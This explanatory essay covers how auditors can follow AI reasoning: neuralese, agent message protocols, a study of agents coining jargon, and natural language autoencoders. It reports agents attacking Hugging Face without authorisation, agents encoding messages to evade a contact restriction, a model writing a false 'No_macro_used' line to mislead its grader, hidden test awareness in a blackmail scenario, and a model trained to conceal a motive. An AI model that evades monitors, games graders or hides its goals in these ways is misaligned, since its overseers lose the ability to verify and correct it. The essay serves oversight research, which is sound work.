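"Neuralese" is an informal name for reasoning in a model's own numbers instead of words. In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra. In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to reconstruct how OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in July.

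According to Kahn, several critics were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could follow their models' reasoning.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cares deeply about monitoring chains of thought and had limited its use of the technique to keep the reasoning legible. He said that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Pachocki and two of the critics, Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, had all signed the 2025 position paper, so both sides agree that the ability to monitor chains of thought is worth protecting.

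If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra still has to write down intermediate results on long problems, and the original bookshelf argument applies to it with a somewhat higher limit. But outsiders couldn't check the figure, because OpenAI had not published the architecture. Depth also measures only how many steps a model can take before it writes something, and a more capable model may do more in the same number of steps.

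OpenAI's own tests give a more direct reason for concern. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI doesn't attribute the decline to recurrent depth, and Pachocki had said that he expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. OpenAI adds that the findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall.

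In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Astra may behave better, but a less monitorable model would also receive fewer flags if they depend partly on what the model writes in its chain of thought. To tell these explanations apart, an auditor needs evidence from outside the chain, such as a record of the model's actions. OpenAI says the results make it important to develop auditing techniques that go beyond reading chains of thought.

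## Messages between AI agents

AI agents, which are language models that use tools and act over many steps, increasingly work in groups and message each other. An agent writes these messages for other agents to act on, whereas it writes its chain of thought for itself. An auditor who reads the messages can therefore learn how the agents divided the work and which agent asked for what, if the words mean the same to her as to the agents. Researchers began to standardise messages between software agents in the 1990s, long before agents could write English.

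### A type for every message

The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) came out of a US research programme in the early 1990s. Its designers separated what a message is about from what the sender is doing with it, such as telling or asking. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), which companies and researchers founded in 1996, followed the same idea in its own language, FIPA-ACL. Its message types include "inform" and "request". Suppose the agent of a branch library tells the agent at the main desk about Carla. In slightly simplified form, the message looks like this:

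```
(inform
  :sender    branch
  :receiver  desk
  :content   "((overdue carla))"
  :language  fipa-sl
  :ontology  library)
```

The last two lines name the notation of the content and the vocabulary that defines "overdue", so an auditor knows where to look the word up. FIPA also gave each type a formal semantics. For "inform", with sender i, receiver j and content φ, it is:

```
i may send it if:   Bᵢ φ  ∧  ¬Bᵢ( Bifⱼ φ ∨ Uifⱼ φ )
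intended effect:    Bⱼ φ
```

Bᵢ φ means that i believes φ. The rest of the first line means that i doesn't think j already has a view on φ, whether a firm belief (Bif) or a leaning one way or the other (Uif). After the message, j should believe φ too.

The definition is exact, but an auditor can't apply it because the log records only what the branch's agent sent, not what it believed. If the agent passes on a wrong record in good faith, it follows the rule. But if it reports something it believes is false, it breaks the rule even when the report happens to be true, and an auditor would find no error in the log.

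### Public commitments

Michael Wooldridge made this objection precise in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (1998) by asking when an independent observer could determine whether an agent conforms to the semantics of its language. For FIPA-ACL, even the agent's source code isn't enough, because there is no general method to work out what an arbitrary program believes. Designers could define belief through the states of a particular kind of program, for example by saying that the branch's agent believes whatever is in its loan table. An auditor could then check conformance, but only for programs of that kind and only with access to them.

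In *Agent Communication Languages* (1998), Munindar Singh objected to defining the meaning of messages by agents' mental states at all. He blamed this approach partly for the fact that agents from different vendors still couldn't communicate. Because communication is a social act, he wanted its meaning to depend on the participants' public obligations to each other. On this view, an agent that informs another of something commits itself to the truth of what it said.

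The two definitions come apart when the branch reports that Carla has an overdue book:

| In fact, her book is | The branch's agent believes it is | Follows FIPA's belief rule | Keeps the commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| overdue | overdue | yes | yes |
| overdue | returned | no | yes |
| returned | overdue | yes | no |
| returned | returned | no | no |

An auditor can fill in the last column from the loan records, but not the one before it. Promises can also be checked against the records. If the branch's agent agrees to hold a book for Ana until Friday and the records show that it lent the book to somebody else on Thursday, it broke a commitment, whatever it intended.

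Checking commitments doesn't expose every lie, because an agent that says something true while believing it is false still keeps its commitment. Somebody also has to specify which commitments each type of message creates, and the auditor needs a record of what happened afterwards. These are drawbacks, but auditors of contracts and accounts already work this way.

### What today's protocols standardise

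The two best-known protocols for today's agents define the form of messages but almost nothing about their meaning. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects a language model to tools and data. A server publishes a list of its tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for the inputs, which might require a member number to be an integer. When the model calls a tool, its application sends the tool's name and the inputs in a standard form. A program can check the inputs against the schema, but it can't check whether the description is accurate. The specification warns applications not to rely on a server's "read-only" label for a tool unless they trust the server.

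Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents with each other. An agent publishes a card that describes its skills, and another agent can then send it a task. The protocol defines the states of a task, such as "working", "input-required", "completed" and "failed". Suppose the desk's agent asks the branch whether Ana may borrow. Reduced to its essentials, the answer might be:

```
{
  "taskId": "loan-check-17",
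  "state":  "completed",
  "parts":  [ { "text": "Ana is clear, on the same basis as Ben." } ]
}
```

Any A2A program can read from this that the branch has finished, but the sentence itself is free text. "Clear" might mean that Ana has no overdue books at this branch, or that she has no overdue books anywhere and no fines. Ben passed the earlier check only because his loan had no due date, so "on the same basis" could mean that nobody has looked at complete records. A2A lets agents send structured data instead of a sentence but doesn't require it, and it has no counterpart to FIPA's formal definitions of message types. It is also designed on the principle that agents can cooperate without revealing their internal reasoning or tools. Companies have good commercial reasons to want this, but it means that someone auditing the messages can't expect to find out how an agent reached its answer.

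Both protocols are open standards. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and in December 2025 gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. This foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The Agentic AI Foundation's board controls its budget, but not MCP's specification. Anyone may publicly propose changes to the specification, and MCP's maintainers decide on them. Google released A2A in April 2025 and transferred it to the Linux Foundation two months later. A steering committee from several companies directs A2A's technical work there.

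### Eight simulated societies

If the content is free text, agents can change what the words mean. In September 2026, the New York company Emergence published a study in which agents did this. The company set up eight virtual worlds with ten agents each. Seven worlds each ran on a different model: Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek v4 Pro or Mistral Medium 3.5. The eighth mixed several of them. The agents had roles, lasting memories and more than 120 tools, including web browsing. They could vote on shared decisions, and according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), they had a central bank and a reputation system. Most worlds ran for 16 days, but Grok's died out on the fourth.

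Nobody asked the agents to invent words. Individual agents did so anyway, and others adopted them. La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* gives counts for several of these expressions:

| Expression | World | Meaning | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ledger remembers who | Mistral | Your past actions are on record and will count | almost 5,000 |
| cold read | mixed | An independent check to settle a dispute | 1,472 |
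| name-first | Claude | Taking responsibility for a claim by putting your name to it | 1,065 |
| clean null | GPT | A verified absence of a signal, which counts as evidence | 863 |

Some of these words are useful. "Clean null", for example, distinguishes a known absence from a gap in the records, as Wikidata does when it records that a property has no value.

Other messages were harder to understand. An agent in Claude's world described "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". "Cold hands" were independent reviewers, so the paper had presumably improved with each of three reviews. An agent in DeepSeek's world wrote that "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted". Demurrage is a charge for holding on to an asset. La Nación lists the agent's sentence among the expressions that the researchers never deciphered, although SmarterArticles argues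 that such sentences are compressed rather than encrypted, because a reader can recover the parts. The sentence might mean that a holding charge and a shared memory of people's conduct together make a rule that nobody can evade, but we can't tell without asking the agents or seeing what they did next.

### How many messages were unreadable

Press accounts disagree on how many of the agents' messages the researchers couldn't understand. La Nación reports that within the first days, the share rose to about 55% in Gemini's world, 50% in GPT's and over 40% in Claude's. DeepSeek's reached 20%, and Qwen's and Mistral's mostly stayed below 5%. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты» для общения*, which draws on the full report, gives 40%, 35% and 30% for Gemini, GPT and Claude. The Insider's figures probably cover the whole run, and La Nación's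 an early peak. If so, the messages became easier to understand later in the run, not steadily harder.

The accounts also differ on who judged the messages. According to SmarterArticles, human reviewers couldn't follow them. According to The Insider, other language models rated them and were told to decide whether a technically trained observer could recover the general meaning. The Insider's version is more likely to be right because it is more specific and comes from the report. If so, the 40% is a model's estimate of what a person would understand, and such estimates can change a lot with the instruction, as Young found for judgements of faithfulness. A better test, similar to Kuhn's experiment with diagrams, would have people read the messages, with or without a list of the coined terms, and then answer questions about what the agents agreed to do.

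Outsiders couldn't run that test when SmarterArticles described the available data in late September, because Emergence had published the worlds' configuration and interactive replays but not the full transcripts of the agents' tool calls. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, adds that the study is a preprint and that each world ran only once. The difference between Gemini's 55% and Mistral's 5% may therefore reflect the models alone, or partly chance events early in each world.

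### Ordinary jargon, or a problem for oversight

Andrea Baronchelli, who has studied for twenty years how groups settle on common words, isn't surprised by the agents' messages. In a 2006 model called the Naming Game, simple agents met in pairs, proposed names for things and learned from each encounter. One name eventually displaced the others without any leader. Groups of people behaved similarly in a 2015 experiment, and so did language models in a later one. A shared expression saves effort for agents that meet repeatedly, remember earlier exchanges and have to coordinate. RBC-Ukraine's *Втрата контролю над алгоритмами* reports that Tony Thorne, a linguist at King's College London, compared the messages to slang and business jargon, which strengthen a group's identity and exclude outsiders.

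In an earlier case, from 2017, the language of Facebook's negotiating programs drifted into repetitive strings during training, when nothing rewarded proper English. The agents at Emergence, however, ran on finished commercial models, so their expressions must have spread through messages and memories. A developer can test a model thoroughly before release and still miss words that appear only after a group of agents has worked together for a week.

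"Jargon" therefore explains why the words arose, but they can still hinder an auditor. An outsider who doesn't understand medical jargon can consult a dictionary or ask another doctor. The vocabulary of a simulated society that lasts 16 days has no dictionary, and only the agents under inspection speak it. In RBC-Ukraine's report, Niall Curry of the University of Liverpool worries that people can't be sure what the agents did if they can't understand the exchanges.

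The Insider notes that the study doesn't treat shared jargon as evidence that the agents meant to hide anything, although La Nación's headline describes them as inventing a language to keep humans out. El Día's *Agentes de IA crean un lenguaje propio y complican el control humano* reports a troubling episode in which agents in Claude's world tried to contact the outside, against the rules, and began to encode messages to get around the restriction. An auditor should treat this encoding separately from "name-first", because its purpose was to defeat a control.

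Agents can also behave badly while using words people can read. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, they coordinated on a message board with terms such as HOLD, VETO and STOP. These conventions made the group more effective at an attack nobody had authorised. Baronchelli points out that some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and outside their task, but joined in because helping the group seemed useful.

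The Emergence study can't show what causes a new vocabulary, because so much was happening in each world. *GlossoGen* (2026) is a more controlled experiment, in which agents with different information and a limited communication budget handle an emergency together. The agents developed languages that were no longer English when the budget was tight, they had a stage for discussing what went wrong, and the models were capable enough. These languages had productive rules, meaning agents could combine known parts into new expressions. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) presents these as early results. They suggest that developers shouldn't penalize agents for each word in messages that people will have to audit, though companies will be tempted to do so because text uses computing power.

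### What an auditor needs besides the log

The simplest addition is a maintained glossary that records what each new expression means, which message introduced it and when its use changed. The Emergence researchers worked out what "cold read" and "clean null" meant, so at least some entries are feasible. *GlossoGen* also found that new agents can learn an existing language, sometimes even when their models are too weak to have created one. An auditor could therefore have a new agent learn the language and translate it, though she would still have to test the translations. Nobody seems to have measured whether a glossary helps human auditors find more errors.

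*From Signals to Structure* (2026) shows how a glossary might work and where it falls short. In its game, one agent has to tell another which object it means, using only a few meaningless letters. In some versions, agents keep a ten-slot codebook, which they can add to or edit as conventions form. The sender also explains each message in at most 20 words. In a sample output, it sends A B A and explains that this code stands for a small red circle, but that the target is a small blue circle, identified by elimination. A reader with only the codebook would have got the colour wrong.

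The second remedy is to require such an explanation, a paraphrase of the message. It takes little effort to produce, and a reader can follow it without learning the jargon. But the agent that writes the message also writes the paraphrase, and it may leave something out, as models often left planted hints out of their chains of thought. One check is to give a fresh agent only the paraphrase and see whether it does the same thing as an agent given the original. A stricter design would deliver only the paraphrase, so people would read the same text the receiver acts on. Agents could still give ordinary words private meanings, but they would have less room to do it.

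Typed content goes further. The branch could answer the question about Ana in fields that the library has defined in advance:

```
{
  "member":          "ana",
  "overdueLoans":    0,
  "recordsComplete": true,
  "checkedOn":       "2026-05-20"
}
```

A program can reject an answer that lacks any of these fields. In Ben's case, the branch would have to put "false" in the third field or publicly commit to something that the records contradict. This is a modern version of Singh's proposal, and A2A's structured data can already carry such answers. The evidence comes from single models, which followed a checklist much more reliably when an external tool computed the answer from it. The finding probably applies to groups of agents too, at least for routine questions with known answers. Required fields won't work for discussing an unforeseen problem, because nobody knows beforehand which fields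 are needed. A typed record can also contain invented values.

For these cases the auditor needs records of what the agents did and a way to tell who wrote what. Some agents on the message board in the Hugging Face case began signing their messages cryptographically after others impersonated them. A signature shows which key signed a message but doesn't establish that the message is true. The amount of text is also a problem. *What happens if AI agents start speaking their own language?* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that METR, the non-profit that investigated the attack, examined about 1,300 raw chains of thought. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech compares monitoring many agents to listening to a thousand people talking out loud.

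Emergence proposes requiring agents to prove mathematically that an action is safe before they carry it out. Understanding every message would then be less important, but people would have to write down what "safe" means for a society of agents with a bank, a constitution and access to the web.

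## Translating a model's activations into English

An auditor who reads agents' messages or a chain of thought learns only what a model has written down. The activations contain more, but each one is a list of numbers (3,584 in Qwen2.5-7B). The two main ways to make such a list readable are to break it down with a fixed dictionary or to train a model to describe it in ordinary English.

### A dictionary that somebody has to label

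An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after converting it into a restricted code. In a sparse autoencoder, the code is a long list of directions, or features, of which only a few may be active at once. If a model is reading about Carla's late book, a sparse autoencoder might break down one of its activations like this:

```
activation ≈ 2.1 × feature 4071 + 1.3 × feature 882 + 0.4 × feature 19540
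```

Training produces features without names, so a person or another language model has to label each one by reading the passages in which it is most active. If the passages for feature 4071 all mention missed deadlines, the reader might label it "lateness". Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a label can predict when a feature is active and still miss what the feature does. If those passages all came from library notices, for example, "libraries" would fit them just as well.

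Researchers can test a label by changing the feature and seeing how the model's answer changes. In an experiment with a related tool, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A "Texas" feature became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a "California" feature, the model answered "Sacramento", as expected from the labels. But such tests take a lot of human work for each prompt, and a dictionary can't express anything its features don't cover.

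### From numbers to a sentence and back

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the dictionary with English. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

- The verbalizer turns an activation into text. Its prompt asks for a description and contains a special token, and the activation takes the place of the numbers that normally represent that token.
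- The reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. It has only the layers up to the one from which the activation came, plus a final step that adjusts the numbers.

Nobody can grade the descriptions directly, because nobody knows what an activation means. Training therefore rewards descriptions from which the reconstructor can recover the original numbers:

```
reconstruction loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²
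```

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction, and ‖h − ĥ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. All activations are first scaled to length 1.

A verbalizer that starts as a copy of the model writes nonsense, because it was never trained on activations in place of words. To give it a better start, the researchers cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" there. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. Claude's guesses about how models think therefore shaped the descriptions from the start.

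The two models then trained together, repeating these steps:

1. Take a batch of activations from a large collection of text.
2. Let the verbalizer describe them and the reconstructor turn the descriptions back into activations.
3. Use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer's more successful descriptions more likely.
4. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce its error on the same descriptions.

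A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to how it wrote after the first stage. The penalty uses the same kind of distance that Sullivan and Koller use to measure language drift. The reconstruction loss does not require readable text, and in some early runs without the summaries, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions improved.

### How much of the activation survives

The researchers report the quality of the reconstructions as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

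```
FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)
```

The symbol h̄ stands for the average activation. An NLA that ignored its input and always returned this average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Suppose there are only two activations, each with two numbers:

| Activation h | Reconstruction ĥ | ‖h − ĥ‖² | ‖h − h̄‖², with h̄ = (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0.5 |
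| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The FVE is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. The NLAs in the study typically had an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and reached 0.6 to 0.8 after joint training. An FVE of 0.6 doesn't mean that 60% of the claims in a description are true, because the formula compares only numbers.

The researchers also used five tasks with known answers to check whether the descriptions became more informative during training. Scores rose for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification task, the score for descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations rose from 83% to 86%.

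### A rhyme and a reply in Russian

Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model wrote the next, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit several times. The model then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

To find out whether this plan affected the rhyme, the researchers edited the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation:

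```
Δ     = reconstruction of edited text − reconstruction of original text
new h = h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖
```

The number α sets the strength of the push. When it was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house", but the method worked only about half the time. Some lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers instead replaced the activation with one reconstructed from the edited text, the rhyme didn't change. The description therefore captured something that influences the rhyme, but probably not the whole plan.

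The descriptions also helped researchers repair a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian even before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply long before the model used it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. This made the researchers suspect the training data, where they found prompts translated into English next to answers left in the original language.

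The faulty data are good evidence because the researchers could inspect them without the NLA. The researchers treat the NLA's descriptions as a source of hypotheses and look for confirmation elsewhere.

### Suspicions that a model doesn't write down

Safety tests are less informative if a model knows it is being tested and behaves better as a result. The model may not mention this in its chain of thought. In one test, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. In one run, it declined and wrote nothing about being tested, but an NLA description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

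To measure this, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had a language model look for signs of test awareness in their descriptions. One sign was enough to flag the whole transcript. The language model flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model being evaluated never mentioned a test. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports rates of 26% for a well-known programming benchmark and 16% for a test of whether the model destroys files. The rate was below 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

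The comparison with ordinary use matters because the rule flags a transcript if just one of 50 descriptions contains a sign, which makes it sensitive to mistakes. If one description in a thousand contained a false sign, the rule would flag about 5% of transcripts. Among 50 of Anthropic's own programming sessions, it flagged two, both about designing evaluations. The researchers treat this 4% as an approximate noise level, though 50 sessions are too few to measure it well.

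They also tried to change the model's suspicion. Pushing its activations towards or away from "I am being tested" raised or lowered the rate, as expected. Making the prompts more realistic did not raise it in any of eleven evaluations, although several of the changes in the rate were too small to rule out chance.

Šekrst and Geld accept that the NLA detects a difference between tests and real use. But they argue that it could be detecting a benchmark's artificial wording or format, which would produce the same difference, rather than a belief about being tested. The rates also can't serve as probabilities. In the blackmail test, the NLA method flagged fewer transcripts than a check of the model's own written remarks did, apparently because the 50 random tokens often missed the relevant part of a long response.

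Awareness of a grader is a related problem. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to solve a task without macros, but it used one and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. The descriptions presented this line as a way to mislead the grader, although the model's written output never mentioned a grader.

The researchers examined such awareness in a simpler setting. They told Opus 4.6 in the system prompt that even numbers earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd number. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and pushed the activation to match, the model gave many more odd numbers than after a random push. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the push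 may simply work like a new instruction in the prompt. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

### An audit with a known answer

Researchers had previously trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive. They first gave it documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases of these programs, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

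An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to find the motive. It could talk to the model and, in some conditions, use other tools. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when it had a sparse autoencoder. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and found a description that attributed this to known biases of reward models.

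That is a clear improvement, but the agent still failed in at least 85% of attempts. The NLA helped it find the motive behind the odd behaviours, but not significantly more of the behaviours themselves. When the agent could search the documents from the first stage of training, it often found the fictional study almost immediately and gained nothing from the NLA.

The result also depended on the layer. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. The output of NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned individual biases but not the motive. In an unfamiliar model, an auditor wouldn't know in advance which layer to read.

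The NLA's training data didn't include the invented documents, but its verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, which had learned from them. Some of what the verbalizer wrote may therefore have come from those documents and not from the activation. This may not matter to an auditor who only wants to find the motive, but it makes the experiment weaker evidence that NLAs translate activations accurately.

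### Activation oracles

An auditor with a specific suspicion may prefer to use an activation oracle, a language model that receives an activation and a question, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?", and answers in English. Researchers train the oracle on examples with known answers. For instance, if a user has told the assistant to talk about quantum mechanics, the oracle should answer "quantum mechanics" when asked for the topic of the assistant's next reply.

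However, an oracle asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian can guess a plausible answer from the question, without relying on the activation. An unprompted mention of Russian by an NLA is better evidence. In tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, rewording a question changed an oracle's score by up to ten percentage points. When asked about a model's response to a question on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a made-up, unrelated theory about memorable brand names.

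They also trained NLA verbalizers further to turn them into oracles. These did better than oracles without this preparation, but a simpler method that needed fewer resources was often as good. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites a study in which oracles uncovered secrets that had been trained into a model and never appeared in the conversation. But it also cites Li and colleagues, who found that a reader who sees only the conversation could solve the existing benchmarks for such tools. A high score on them therefore doesn't prove that an oracle read anything from the activation.

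### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain details that aren't in the text the model was reading. For example, the description for a text about Korean history named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more often correct than claims about names or quotations. The share of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, while the descriptions' prose got steadily worse.

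In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), Lek, Xia and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that false claims increased. They had a language model split each description into single claims and compare these with the original text. The text contradicted or didn't support 78% to 84% of the claims. For four NLAs that Anthropic had released, the figure was 76% to 93%. Some of these claims may still be right about the activation, since the text can't confirm what a model plans to write next. But many are plainly wrong. One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave it as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

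Even that description correctly conveys that the text is about somebody's real name, which helps explain why such descriptions can be useful even when they are false. A language model given only the descriptions could pick the actual continuation of a text from ten options at least 96% of the time.

The first training stage also has a lasting effect. Zhang and Turner, whose results Denamganaï reports, first trained one NLA on implausible descriptions and another on normal ones. The two ended with almost the same FVE, 0.68 and 0.70, but a language model judged only 0.7% of the implausible NLA's claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the normal one's. The normal NLA had started at 21%, so training for reconstruction evidently did little to make the claims true.

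Anthropic's researchers recommend reading for themes and trusting a claim more if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. In their data, recurring claims were more likely to be true. But recurrence isn't independent confirmation, because neighbouring activations have much in common and the same verbalizer can repeat its mistake.

The compute needed to generate descriptions also limits how much an auditor can read. The NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so a 10,000-token transcript would produce five million tokens of description for a single layer. The researchers consider this about the practical limit.

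### Testing for a hidden code

The verbalizer and the reconstructor are trained together, so they could develop a private code. For example, the verbalizer might start a description with "Formal" whenever the model is about to refuse a request, and the reconstructor might learn that the word signals a refusal. Reconstruction would improve, but a person would take the word as only a remark about style.

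The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French, then measuring the FVE again. These changes preserve the meaning but should break a code that depends on particular words or their order. The FVE fell only slightly, and the gap didn't grow during training. The FVE fell much more when they shortened the descriptions or removed contradictions, but those changes also remove information.

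Denamganaï ran a similar test on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Half of the paraphrases moved the reconstruction at most 2.1% of the way to the one produced from a description of an unrelated conversation. Shuffling the words moved it about 15% of the way, so the reconstruction depends on word order. A few paraphrases changed the reconstruction far more than the rest, and nobody could tell which ones by reading them.

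A code could also survive paraphrasing. If the verbalizer writes "copyright" whenever the activation is about trademarks, the French translation still refers to copyright, and the reconstructor may decode that as trademarks. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) used artificial stories and market scenes, where he knew exactly what each activation could contain. He found codes made of false statements in all five standard training runs.

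He detected them by giving the descriptions to a second reconstructor that hadn't trained with the verbalizer. True claims still affected its reconstructions, while the coded ones mostly lost their effect. An auditor should therefore use a separate reconstructor as well as paraphrases.

### Good enough to identify, but not to describe

The most serious objection is that a description may score well on the reconstruction test even when part of it is false. Suppose an NLA describes an activation from the library's model like this: "The text is about Carla's overdue book. The model is about to refuse her because of it." The reconstructor may be able to recover the activation from the first sentence alone, so the score may hardly change if we replace the second with "The model is about to refuse her because she complained last week". But an auditor checking whether the model's stated reason is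 faithful needs the second sentence to be right.

Šekrst and Geld distinguish between identifying a model's internal state and explaining what that state does. They compare an English description of the state to a witness who can pick a suspect out of a police lineup but can't say what he did. Chains of thought have a similar weakness when training rewards only the final answer.

Sviatoslav Chalnev, who independently developed a method much like NLAs, found early evidence of this gap. One of his descriptions was enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases. But Chalnev thought this mostly confirmed that the cycle was working, "not that the descriptions are good". Simple classifiers that read the activations directly sorted them into categories better than his system did.

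Denamganaï measured identification and truth separately. For 40 conversations, he compared each original description with descriptions of other conversations and with copies of the original that had one claim changed, for example "trademark" to "copyright". He used the NLA's reconstructor to turn each text into an activation, then checked which text's activation was closer to the real one.

| Rival description | How often the original won |
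|---|---|
| Description of another conversation | 100% (320 of 320 comparisons) |
| Same description with one claim changed | 60% |
| Same description with one word swapped, whether or not a claim became false | 48% to 51% |

The 60% comes from 35 conversations, and its margin of error runs from 47% to 73%. That range includes the 50% that guessing would give, so the reconstructor may have had no ability to detect the false claim. Making one claim false increased the reconstruction error by an average of 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees.

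The test favoured the NLA because the reconstructor could compare each description with the real activation, which a human reader can't do. It may also have been too harsh, because Denamganaï had to assume that the original descriptions were true. Lek and colleagues found that the text didn't support most claims from a released NLA for the same model, and if a claim was already wrong, there is no reason for a different wrong claim to score worse. Denamganaï also tested only claims that a reader could check against the conversation, so he didn't measure how well NLAs describe plans and motives, which is what auditors most need them for.

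Dingeto tested 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B by reversing each in turn. The reconstruction depended noticeably on only about 2% of them. His method misses many cases, but even if it missed three out of four, the share would be only about 8%. The reconstruction score held up when he paraphrased the descriptions but fell sharply when he masked their content words, so it seems to depend more on the gist of a description than on its details.

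Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence to the contrary, having found that deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one. Šekrst and Geld answer that false claims close to the topic also mattered more than unrelated ones. This suggests that a claim's effect on the reconstruction depends on how close it is to the topic, and that true claims are usually the closest. Both sides agree that the score can't establish that a particular claim is true.

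They differ on whether other evidence can fill the gap. Anthropic's researchers confirmed their main cases by other means, such as the training data behind the Russian replies. Šekrst and Geld object that for hidden goals and strategic deception, the truth is known only when researchers have planted it in a test model. Their objection seems right for motives, but the rabbit experiment suggests a partial check that works on any model. An auditor can edit a claim and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the claim. If it does, she can push the model's activations in the direction of that change and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. Šekrst and Geld propose this too. They also want NLA output to put the identifying and characterising parts in separate fields, include the known error rate, and mark untested characterisations as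 hypotheses.

### A reward for more than the best guess

Lek and colleagues tried to improve the descriptions by changing the reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, east, south or west. The description "east or west" rules out half of the possibilities but earns no extra reward. The reconstructor must return a single direction, and because east and west cancel out, it can't make a better guess than it could without the description.

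In their method, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a copy of the activation with random noise added and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between north and east, "east or west" now settles the matter. The verbalizer therefore earns a reward for narrowing down the possibilities even when the best single guess stays the same. Lek and colleagues compared this with their own standard NLAs:

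| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard | Flow-NLA | Writing defects per description, standard | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 72% | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 78% | 61% | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81% | 73% | 1.5 | 0.8 |

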